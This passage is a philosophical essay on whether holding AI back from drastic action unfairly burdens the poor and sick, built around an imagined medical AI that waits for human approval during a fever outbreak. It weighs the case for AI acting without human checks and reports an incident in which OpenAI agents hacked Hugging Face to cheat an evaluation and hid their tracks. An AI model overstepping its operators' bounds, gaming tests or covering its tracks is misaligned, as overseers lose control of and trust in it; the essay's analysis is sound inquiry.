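# Who bears the cost when AI is held back from aggressive intervention

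## The complaint against restraint and the ideas behind it

People who worry about advanced AI often propose restraint, which means delaying an AI system, limiting who can use it, or limiting what it may do, for example by designing it to take no drastic steps on its own. The aim is to lower the risk of catastrophe, an outcome in which AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all people. But a capable AI might also find cures, raise incomes or rescue people from disasters. A forgone benefit is one that someone would have received without restraint. The poor and the sick need such benefits most, which leads to the complaint that restraint may unfairly burden the people who are already worst off for the sake of safety that everyone enjoys.

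In an imaginary case, a medical AI reads the records of every clinic in a poor region of three million people, where a fever is killing several hundred a week. From the pattern of recoveries, it works out that two cheap drugs, both already in the region's warehouses, would probably save many of the dying if nurses gave them together. It could change the clinics' dosing instructions and delivery schedules that afternoon. But its makers built it to wait for human approval before any action on that scale, so it files a recommendation. Doctors run a six-week trial. A board that oversees AI systems then spends another four weeks looking for a fault or hidden aim in the system that the doctors would have missed. The board approves, and the drugs work. Over the ten weeks, 1,500 people have died whom the treatment would have saved, 150 each week.

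The makers ruled out aggressive intervention, meaning large-scale or drastic action by an AI to produce benefits without waiting for ordinary human checks. Not all of the 1,500 deaths count toward the complaint against this restraint. Doctors would have wanted the six-week trial even if a human colleague had proposed the treatment, because the two drugs together might have poisoned people, and the trial protected the same patients who had to wait for it. The board that took a further four weeks exists because an AI used to acting without doctors' approval might one day do so in pursuit of an aim nobody shares. Its caution protects people everywhere, but the 600 who died during its review all lived in one region. The size of the loss therefore depends on the baseline, the situation against which one measures a person's gain or loss. The region lost 1,500 lives if the baseline is an AI that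 acts at once, and 600 if it is a clever doctor who had the same idea and needed only a trial.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the complaint has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Restraint gives up or delays benefits.
2. The loss falls mostly on the poor and the sick.
3. Everyone shares the protection that restraint buys.
4. It is unfair to make the worst off pay most for a shared good without their consent or compensation.

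So restraint is unfair.

Who loses and who gains are largely questions of fact, which better evidence could in principle settle. Whether it is unfair to make the worst off bear the burden of a good that everyone enjoys is a moral question. The argument also depends on a fact missing from the list, that the worst off have neither agreed to restraint nor received anything in return. This is plainly true in the fever region, where nobody asked the patients and the board sent their families nothing. But a government could change this without loosening the restraints on the AI.

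The conclusion is therefore weaker than it may look. A policy can be unfair and still be right on balance, and even if it is wrong, its opposite may not be right. Suppose a city builds a flood wall through its poorest quarter and pulls down the houses there to make room. The city may well have been right to build the wall, but it wronged the tenants by sending them away with nothing. Someone who accepts all four premises could take the same view of restraint and ask for compensation or faster approval instead of an AI that acts alone.

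A critic can dispute the complaint on several points, including its claim that patients "pay" for the AI's restraint. The patients died of a fever, and if the baseline is a world in which nobody built the medical AI, the board took nothing from them. Whether missing out on a rescue counts as bearing a cost is disputed, and much of the complaint's force depends on the answer. The case also assumes that there are drugs in the warehouses and nurses to give them. If either were missing, the region would have gained little from a bolder AI and so lost little through restraint.

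The protection also benefits people unequally, even though it covers everybody. A catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, but what a person gains by avoiding it depends on the life she otherwise had ahead of her. Someone with a month to live gains at most a month, far less than a healthy child. This strengthens the complaint, at least for the sick, who give up the most and get the least back.

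Neither side can easily appeal to consent. No company or government has asked the world's poor whether they want AI held back. Some philosophers would appeal instead to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under specified conditions, but it is disputable how far this can justify an actual burden. Yet a company that releases an unrestrained AI has no better claim to consent. It exposes the people of the fever region to a deadly risk, and they have no seat on its board and no vote in the country that regulates it. Their objection is the reverse complaint, and it rests on the same principle as the original one. Since neither policy has the agreement of the people it endangers, we cannot choose between them on lack of consent alone. We also have to compare how much each policy imposes and on whom. Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if some person could reasonably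 reject the principle allowing it, make this comparison one person at a time. In their technical sense of the word, a person's complaint against a principle is as strong as what she stands to lose under it.

### Three ways to hold an AI back

The fever case involves only one kind of restraint, a limit on what a finished system may do. Companies and governments can also slow the development of new systems or keep most people from using a finished one, and each kind of restraint causes loss in a different way.

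Some prominent figures in the AI industry support slowing development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, renewed a similar call at about the same time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and have argued for a global ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) opposes such a ban, partly because the old and the gravely ill have the least time to wait.

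The harm from a delay depends on how long each person can wait. Suppose slower research moves a cure from 2037 to 2040. A healthy twenty-five-year-old loses almost nothing, but someone who dies of the disease in 2038 loses everything the cure would have given her. Nobody can name the people who lose, because the cure does not yet exist and no one knows whether faster research would have found it. This makes the loss easy to overlook, but also easy to exaggerate, since an advocate of speed can claim that a less restrained AI would have found any cure he likes.

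Under restricted release, the system exists but only some people can use it. A developer might open a powerful biology model only to institutions that pass a security review, because it fears that someone else would use the model to make a weapon. A teaching hospital in a rich capital has a compliance office and passes within a month, while a rural clinic with one nurse never applies. Unlike the loss from delay, this loss is comparative, because the people shut out can see others using what they lack, and because the security review comes close to measuring wealth, though nobody designed it to.

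In this kind of case, it matters why the clinic lacks the model. If the clinic cannot afford the subscription, it is just as badly off, but nobody has restrained anything for safety, and lifting every safety rule would not give the nurse access to the model. An accurate estimate of the harm restraint does to the poor must therefore exclude the harm poverty would have caused anyway.

Limits on conduct apply to a system that people already use. The loss comes from what the system doesn't do when people need it, and in the fever region someone with the clinic records could draw up something close to a list of the dead. Two companies have published how they want their own models to behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page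 document, addressed chiefly to Claude, that explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants the model to hold and offers considerations for balancing conflicting interests. Its list of what Claude should be begins with "broadly safe". In the fever region, the relevant conflict is between safety and help. Wherever a developer prioritizes safety in that conflict, some people will go without help that the model could have given.

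Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the company released on 14 September 2026 for its in-house models, bears on the case more directly. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that under the draft, a model must work strictly within the bounds its operators request and may not widen its own goals. Any AI systems it delegates work to must keep to limits at least as strict. Users and operators cannot override some prohibitions, including the one on resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people. BNN Bloomberg adds that the model must treat any violation of the code as a failure. So a model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule should leave the task unfinished. Suppose the region's health ministry, as operator, has told the medical AI to recommend treatments and never to order them. If the AI changed the nurses' instructions by itself, it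 would fail under the code even if all 1,500 patients lived.

According to BNN Bloomberg, so strict a rule is meant to address the worry that an AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft had already begun drafting the code when, in July 2026, a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the hack "a warning shot". Hürriyet Daily News reports that the agents broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. That goal is very different from saving fever patients, but the hack is still relevant to such cases, because a designer who wants to permit drastic action when the goal is good enough must let the model judge which goals qualify, and these models took drastic action for a test score.

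Microsoft says in presenting the draft code that "People matter more than AI." The patients in the fever region could agree and still object to how restraint divides the burden among people, since they wait while billions of others share the protection. The draft allows that burden to be reduced. Operators set the bounds, so the ministry could widen them, or the humans in the chain could answer faster. If the board had taken one week over its review instead of four, 450 of the 600 people who died during it would have lived. Nobody has yet lost anything because of the code itself, which is still a draft. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public comment and plans to use the revised text in developing models from 2027.

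### Adding up lives, and asking whose they are

Most economists would begin with expected value to judge whether the board's four weeks were worth 600 lives. They would multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. A treatment with a 90% chance of saving 100 people and a 10% chance of killing 50 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 lives saved.

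Suppose that making the medical AI answer to the board lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million over the system's lifetime. This number is invented, and nobody knows the true one. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than the 600 lost by waiting. But the system may face more than one outbreak of fever. If waiting leads to 600 deaths each time, the total passes 8,000 at the fourteenth outbreak, and by the same calculation it would then be better to let the AI act. Even people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about restraint, depending on how often they think it prevents something good.

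That sum does not show who dies. To take this into account, philosophers distinguish two ways of judging a policy. Judging it ex ante means looking at people's prospects before the outcome is known, and judging it ex post means looking at how people actually fare in each possible outcome. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and a doctor tosses a coin for it, the patients are equals ex ante because each has an even chance, but ex post one is alive and the other is dead.

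In a single outbreak, the board's review adds 600 deaths among the region's three million people. Before the fever arrives, that is an added risk of 1 in 5,000 for each resident, if all are equally exposed. In exchange, each gets a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of dying in a catastrophe, so the added risk is 200 times the reduction. A person in a rich country with no such fever gets the same cut and takes on no added risk. Restraint can therefore save thousands of lives in expectation and still raise the risk of death for every resident of the region. This is the clearest form of the complaint. If fevers struck rich and poor regions equally often, everyone would carry the same small risk, and little would be unfair ex ante. Ex post, 600 people would still have died because of the review, while millions of their neighbours were unharmed by it.

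The figure of 8,000 lives also rested on the assumption that only people now alive count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which he limits to the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one that includes all the future generations whose existence depends on present choices. Many philosophers define the person-affecting view slightly more broadly, to include people who will exist whatever anyone decides. For example, a couple might be deciding whether to have a child who would be happy. On the impersonal view, the child's happiness is a reason to have her, but on the person-affecting view it is not, because nobody misses out if they decide against it.

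Extinction raises the same question on a vast scale. If 80 billion more people will live as long as no catastrophe comes, counting them raises the value of the one-in-a-million reduction from 8,000 lives to 88,000, and the lives lost by waiting exceed that only at the 147th outbreak. The impersonal view makes restraint much easier to justify. It does not weaken the complaint, and arguably strengthens it, because most of the people who benefit from the patients' waiting have not been born and can never give them anything in return.

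The remaining idea is that a loss to the poor is worse than an equal loss to the rich. Part of this is uncontroversial. A hundred dollars does more good for someone who has little, so anyone who wants to do the most good will tend to give it to her. Prioritarianism goes further and holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, even when its size is measured by how much better it makes her life. One can model this by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding up. Raising one person from 16 units to 25 then adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 4 to 5. Raising someone else from 100 to 109, also nine units, adds only about 0.44. The square root is used for convenience, and any function that flattens as well-being rises would give some priority to the worse off, though how much would vary.

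This view favors the fever patients to a degree. If a life saved in the region counts three times as much as a life saved among the better off, and a tenth of humanity is as poor as the region, each outbreak is equivalent to losing 1,800 lives. But a catastrophe would kill poor people as well, so the weight of the protection also rises, from 8,000 to 9,600. Restraint is still better for a single outbreak, but it becomes worse at the sixth outbreak instead of the fourteenth. Even this may overstate the support for the complaint, because the calculation fixed everyone's weight by how well off they were before anything happened. A rich twenty-year-old who dies in a catastrophe has not had a long or fortunate life, so if priority goes to those who turn out worst off, she has a claim to it too.

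## What the poor and the sick stand to lose

Real deaths give the complaint about the imaginary fever region its force. *Inequalities in Human Mortality* (Global Issues, 2026) estimates that about 64 million people will die in 2026, or roughly 175,000 a day. Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 a day for the toll in a world that forgoes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 13,000 children under five die each day, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). Tuberculosis kills about 3,100 people a day and malaria about 1,700, many of them children under five.

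Even a perfect, instantly available AI could prevent no more than the daily toll. Restraint accounts only for the deaths that a real AI would prevent if unrestrained but not if restrained. The complaint's first two premises depend on how many such deaths there are and whether they are mostly among the poor and the sick.

### Deaths and years of life

Child deaths fit the complaint closely. Of the 4.9 million children who died before age five in 2024, 58% lived in sub-Saharan Africa and another 25% in Southern Asia, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The leading infectious diseases caused 54% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 9% in Europe and Northern America. Malaria deaths are even more concentrated. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of them in its African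 Region and most of them among children under five. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025. Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, reports that 30 countries have 88% of the cases and that India alone has about a quarter.

But tuberculosis and malaria together cause less than 3% of the world's deaths, and deaths from all causes follow a different pattern. The 2026 estimates in *All countries*, a table from France's national institute for population studies (INED), show this for the poorest continent and one of the richest.

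| 2026 estimates (INED) | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,585 million | 743 million |
| Life expectancy at birth | 64.4 years | 79.6 years |
| Deaths under age one, per 1,000 births | 41.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of people aged 65 and over | 3.8% | 21.4% |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 7.5 | 11.4 |

A simple count of deaths doesn't show that the poor lose most from delay. A baby born in Africa can expect 15 fewer years of life than one born in Europe, but Europeans die at a higher rate because so many of them are old. Africa has a little under a fifth of the world's people and a little under a fifth of its deaths, about 11.9 million a year (population multiplied by death rate). If a cure for everything arrived five years late, then at these death rates about 57 of every 1,000 Europeans would die waiting for it, compared with 38 of every 1,000 Africans.

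Counting years of life gives a different answer. About 2.8 million children under five die each year in sub-Saharan Africa. If each would otherwise have lived to 64, those deaths amount to about 180 million lost years of life. Europe has about 8.5 million deaths a year at all ages. If the people who die there would otherwise have lived another 12 years on average, their deaths amount to only around 100 million lost years. The 12-year figure is a guess, but probably not too low.

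Bostrom also claims that poor people have less time left to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He accepts that the gap in average remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but he holds that it neither closes nor reverses. He gives no figure for this, and a rough check suggests that the gap does reverse. For the world as a whole, Bostrom estimates average remaining life by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. The United Nations puts the median age at about 19 in Africa and 43 in Europe, so the same subtraction gives the typical African 45 more years and the typical European 37. The method is crude, because anyone who has reached 19 has already survived the dangers of infancy and can expect to live past the 64 years expected at birth. But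 correcting for that would add more years in Africa than in Europe.

At any given age, the poor have less time left to live. A thirty-year-old in Chad will probably die sooner than a thirty-year-old in Japan. But poor countries have so many children and young adults that, on average, their people seem to have more years ahead of them than people in rich countries. Those with little time left are mainly the old and the gravely ill, and a large share of them live in countries with pensions and good hospitals. The phrase "the poor and the sick" therefore covers three groups with quite different things to lose: sick people in rich countries, sick people in poor countries, and poor people who are well.

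### Sick people in rich countries

A patient with a fatal illness and a good hospital nearby has the most direct interest in faster medical research. Once regulators approve a drug, her doctor can often prescribe it within months. But the drug she needs hasn't been found yet, and AI may help to find it.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug attacks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres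 more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than twenty patients, and the researchers designed the trial mainly to test the drug's safety. Establishing that rentosertib slows the disease would take a much larger trial, and showing that patients live longer would take a longer one.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for further testing, a stage that commonly takes several years. The project began in 2019 and the results of this small trial appeared in 2025, so most of the time went on testing.

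Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that halved the discovery time would cut the total from twelve years to ten, and even one that discovered drugs instantly would leave eight years of testing. AI might also shorten the tests, perhaps by picking out the patients most likely to respond, but finding out whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years still takes five years. Raising the success rate may matter more than saving time. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments.

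A year's pause in AI research usually delays a new drug by a full year, even when most of the wait is testing. A drug that researchers discover in 2028 and test for eight years arrives in 2036, and if they discover it in 2029 it arrives in 2037. Some people take slow trials as proof that restraint does patients little harm, but a long trial only postpones the delay without shortening it. A pause harms patients less only if other drugs are already waiting to be tested. When hospitals and funders can test just ten promising molecules a year and researchers already have forty, finding the forty-first a year later makes no difference to anybody for some time.

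Bostrom accepts part of this. He doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take time to spread worldwide. He expects the great medical gains to come from superintelligence itself. Yet his main model assumes that the death rate drops as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, with no further wait for trials or factories. A superintelligence might not need them, but if it did, people would go on dying for some years after the launch, and 170,000 would overstate the number of lives lost to each day of delay.

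What patients stand to lose also depends on which AI is held back. Insilico used specialised systems for biology and chemistry, and a rule aimed only at the most capable general-purpose models could leave such systems alone. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much wider global ban. According to Bostrom, it covers the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms, so it might well slow drug discovery too.

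### Sick people in poor countries

Most children who die before age five die of causes that doctors already know how to prevent. WHO lists vaccines, treatment for severe malnutrition and skilled care at birth among the cheap, proven measures that would save them. These children die mainly because existing medicine does not reach them, though their countries would also benefit from better medicine.

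The ordinary form of tuberculosis is curable, and treatment succeeds for about 90% of the people who start it, according to Smith (2026), in *WHO report*. But health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2025. Costs exceeded a fifth of yearly income for 47% of households with a tuberculosis patient.

The gap is wider for people whose infection resists rifampicin, the most effective of the standard drugs. About 370,000 people developed this form in 2025, and 42% of them started treatment. Treatment works for roughly 70% of those who get it, so only about 109,000 of the 370,000 can expect to be cured. If an AI designed a drug that cured every patient who took it, and health services gave it to the same 42%, about 47,000 more people would be cured. If every patient instead received the existing treatment, and it worked as well for them as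 it does for present patients, about 150,000 more would be cured, over three times as many. The people whom health services now miss may be harder to cure, because they are poorer or live further from a clinic, but even if treatment worked much less well for them, reaching them would still cure more people than the new drug would.

A lack of money explains much of the shortfall. Spending on tuberculosis reached $6.6 billion in 2025, which is 30% of the yearly target for 2027, according to Shetty. Smith reports that international donors cut their contribution by 14%, to $940 million. Malaria programmes received $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025, according to WHO. These funding gaps did not result from restraint on AI, and AI research cannot fill them.

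The first malaria vaccine shows how slowly a wanted invention can reach people. Scientists at what is now GSK created the vaccine, RTS,S, in 1987, but WHO did not recommend it for wide use until October 2021. By April 2026, 25 countries were rolling out malaria vaccines, aiming to protect 10 million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). Five years after the rollout began, the vaccine was only starting to produce measurable results, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026). Even if an AI had designed the same vaccine in an afternoon, someone would still have had to test it, make it, pay for it and keep it cold on the way to villages.

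Poor people also depend on research. WHO estimates that newer nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent about a million malaria deaths in 2024. But malaria adapts to the tools in use. At least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected resistance to the drugs on which the standard treatment is based, and in 48 countries mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide in ordinary nets. Without new inventions, the same spending will save fewer people each year. Suppose a new drug prevents a fifth of malaria deaths among the people it reaches, and it reaches 40% of those at risk. Even with that limited reach, a year's delay would result in about 49,000 more deaths, compared with 122,000 if the drug reached everyone.

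Where patients mainly need better care rather than new discoveries, an AI can help by improving that care. The best-known test took place at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a trial there of AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a likely mistake. The clinician still makes every decision. The researchers compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors rated a random sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda estimated that if all its clinicians used the tool, it would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and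 treatment errors in about 29,000.

Fewer errors should make patients healthier, but the study didn't establish that they did. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which sells the underlying model, took part in the research. The clinics had electricity, computers, digital records and managers who coached staff in using the tool. A rural clinic without these could expect less benefit from it, at least at first, although its patients may have more to gain because their care is worse to begin with.

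The Penda study matters to the complaint against restraint mainly because its AI was restrained. It gave advice that a human could ignore, and errors still fell. Much of what AI can offer the sick in poor countries may work the same way. Since 2021, for example, WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays as one way to screen adults for tuberculosis, which could help find some of the two million people whom health services miss each year. Such software can flag a shadow on a lung without the power to do anything else, so a rule against drastic action by AI takes nothing from the patient.

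The same requirement for human approval does more harm where doctors are scarce. If an AI must get a doctor's approval before it changes a prescription, a patient in a large teaching hospital may wait ten minutes. In a poor district with one doctor for a hundred thousand people, she may wait a week or never get an answer. This unequal harm is the best factual support for the complaint as it applies to the fever region, and it would exist even if AI never discovered a new drug. But the argument depends on the AI being able to act well with so little human help, and a study in which trained clinicians made the final decision can't show that.

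### Poor people who are well

Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day by the World Bank's estimates, and on any given day most of them are not seriously ill. They might gain income and schooling from AI. A tool that raised one such person's income by a tenth would bring her about $110 a year, and she would lose that sum for each year the tool was delayed. Unlike someone who has died, she could partly make up the loss later, but a child who leaves school early because her parents lacked $110 may never make up the lost schooling.

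The evidence on schooling is promising. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with several hundred secondary-school students in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, students in the programme met after school to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. They then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 higher on English alone. An effect of 0.24 would move a student from the middle of the class to just above the 59th percentile, a gain that few education programmes in poor countries match.

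However, students in the control group had no after-school lessons. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the chatbot and extra hours of teaching, and an ordinary teacher with a textbook might have produced some of the same gain. The trial also took place in city schools where the organisers could provide computers and an internet connection.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well earned more with the adviser, but struggling owners did worse than similar owners without it. One explanation the researchers considered is that struggling owners asked about harder problems. Current models would probably give better advice, but the people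 who need it most may still be unable to act on it. For example, a shopkeeper with no savings can't follow sound advice to buy stock in bulk.

Many poor people could not consult such an adviser. In 2025 the UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income ones. The World Bank and its partner agencies counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. If an AI company cancels a model's release for fear of catastrophe, a farmer without electricity loses nothing she could have used directly. She might still lose indirect benefits, such as better seeds or a better-informed nurse, though these would have depended on other people and institutions adopting the technology.

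Governments could speed up that adoption, but many have little money for it. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), David Grigorian argues that high public debt leaves much of the developing world unable to pay for expensive programmes to build AI industries. He thinks governments could still take the cheaper route of governing better and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI. If he is right, many poor countries could still gain a lot from AI that is already on the market. A pause in the development of new models would not prevent those gains, and for some years these countries might lose less from a pause than countries that already use everything available.

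Over a longer period the position could reverse. Poor countries have often gained from technologies that rich countries paid to develop, such as mobile phones and vaccines, but only after prices fell. If restraint delays a technology's first use in rich countries by three years, it may delay the cheap version by as long. The farmer's loss would then come in the 2040s, when hardly anyone would connect it with a decision made in the 2020s.

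### Shut out of the strongest models

Delay affects all these people at once, whereas limits on access affect particular countries and institutions. At a summit in France that ended in June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American AI models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports this alongside an announcement by Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, that his country was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Wang invited every country to join, and China was already offering cheap or free models to the developing world.

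An arrangement of this kind would presumably exclude governments that lack close ties with Washington. Many of those govern poor countries, though a poor ally might be included when a richer rival is not. Excluded countries would lose the difference between the best model they may use and the best one they could otherwise have had. A free Chinese model makes that difference smaller. If it were six months behind the American models, a clinic in an excluded country would get each improvement six months late.

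A six-month delay is a modest loss for many purposes. Penda's clinicians reduced their errors with a model that OpenAI had released to the general public in 2024, and they could still have used it under a rule that reserved only the newest systems for trusted partners. The loss is greater where people need to keep up with an opponent. A hospital that defends its patient records with last year's AI is vulnerable if criminals attack it with a newer model, and a hospital in a poor country is less likely to have staff who could make up for the weaker tool.

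Governments may also limit access to protect a commercial lead or keep a military advantage over a rival. Losses from such limits, like those from an unaffordable subscription, are not due to restraint. A limit meant to prevent catastrophe also has to work. If a rival country gives away a model that is nearly as capable and no safer, the limit gives the excluded clinics and everyone else very little protection, and the clinics still go without the better model.

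## Whether a missed benefit counts as a burden

People usually bear a burden by giving something up, as a tenant does when a city pulls down her house to build a flood wall. A patient who dies two years before a cure arrives gives up nothing she had. Whether she has a complaint against holding AI back depends on the baseline. She has one if the baseline is the life she would have had with an earlier cure, but not if it is what she already had.

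### One patient and three baselines

Suppose again that restraint delays a cure from 2037 to 2040, and that a woman has the disease and will die of it in 2038 without the cure. With it, she would live until 2068.

Restraint takes nothing away from what she has now, because she already has the disease and no cure. Her health will get worse, but the disease will cause that decline.

She loses thirty years compared with a world without restraint. But this figure is too high, because that world would also have been more dangerous. Suppose it had a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2036, and restraint removes that chance entirely. She then gives up a 90% chance of thirty more years and avoids a 10% chance of dying two years early, an expected loss of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 2 = 26.8 years. If health services would have given the cure to only two in five patients like her, the expected loss falls to 10.6 years.

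One can also compare her position with what she is entitled to. If she is entitled to a fair share of whatever medicine exists, she has lost nothing by 2038, because nobody else has the cure either. If she is entitled to have researchers work as fast as they safely can, her loss depends on how long reasonable precautions would have delayed the cure. Suppose needless precautions pushed it back to 2040. If reasonable ones alone would have delayed it only until early 2038, in time to save her, she has lost all thirty years to needless caution. But if they would have delayed it until 2039, she would have died anyway, and the extra year of delay did not harm her.

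If the present is the baseline, missing out on a future benefit is never a burden, so restraint imposes none. The complaint against restraint therefore depends on one of the other two baselines, and each has its own difficulty.

Defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened counts too many events as harms. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, discuss the view that an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. In their main example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this view Batman's decision harmed him, which seems wrong. By the same reasoning, a biologist who retires a year before she would have found a cure harms everyone who dies waiting for it.

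In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Justin Klocksiem answers that Robin suffers a harm but that Batman has not harmed him, because Batman is not responsible for the harm in the right way. Carlson and colleagues object that a person who does something that is a harm to Robin has surely harmed Robin. They may be right about the word "harm". Still, how much the woman missed is a separate question from whether anyone owed it to her, and the second baseline measures only how much she missed.

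A baseline of entitlement has the opposite problem, because it can assume what the complaint is supposed to prove. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing unjust economic rules on them, and he measures the harm against what would happen under minimally just rules. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, replies that the argument depends on what "just" means. If it means even-handed rules on trade and finance, a lot of poverty would remain, because governments can still neglect their own poor, and Pogge could not count that poverty as harm. If it means that nobody needlessly falls below a decent minimum, all avoidable poverty is harm by definition, but the baseline then includes a demanding moral principle that has to be defended. Likewise, anyone who includes a right to the earliest possible cure in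 the baseline will always conclude that delay harms the patient.

Wording can also shift the baseline without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain plan. Another group read the same plans described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. The same shift can happen with the 600 people who died during the board's review in the fever region, because their deaths can be described either as lives lost to the review or as 600 more lives the AI could have saved.

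### Withholding help and blocking it

The simplest reply to the complaint is that the disease killed the woman, and that nobody owes her a cure that nobody has made. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) goes further. He imagines a medical researcher who makes an effective drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He argues that the researcher leaves no one worse off, because other people can still get the chemicals and he has taken nothing else from them. If the researcher wrongs nobody by withholding a drug he has already made, it is hard to see how a company wrongs anybody by never developing one.

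But Nozick qualifies this by suggesting that patents should expire after roughly the time independent discovery would have taken, since someone else would probably have come up with the invention later. A company that holds back its own AI model leaves its rivals free to look for the cure, whereas a government that bans the research stops the rivals too, and so keeps the woman from a cure that someone else was willing to offer her. Nozick's reasoning is therefore a much better defense of a company's caution than of a ban.

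Jeff McMahan's work on doing and allowing harm supports the same conclusion. In one of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a remote village, so he phones to stop it. In another, someone jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away. McMahan holds that the man merely allows the villagers to die, because the aid was his own and had not yet begun to work, while the enemy kills the jumper, because the net was someone else's and would have stayed up by itself.

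A company that delays its own model resembles the man on the phone, while a ministry that forbids another company's model is closer to the enemy, though without the malice. MatthewJBar, a commenter in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, compares such a ministry to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing protection as a separate category. They think we must sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely failing to help, but less than to avoid doing harm outright.

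The surgeon comparison leaves out that the restraint is meant to protect other people. An ordinary operation endangers only the patient, who wants it. If the operation might also burn down the hospital, the people in the other wards would have a say, and someone who stopped the surgeon for their sake would be much less to blame. The ministry also stops a company from starting to make a net, which seems less bad than pulling one out from under a falling man. So the woman has some complaint against a ban even if nobody owed her a cure, but how strong her complaint is depends on how great the danger to others really was.

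### Five grounds for a claim on technology

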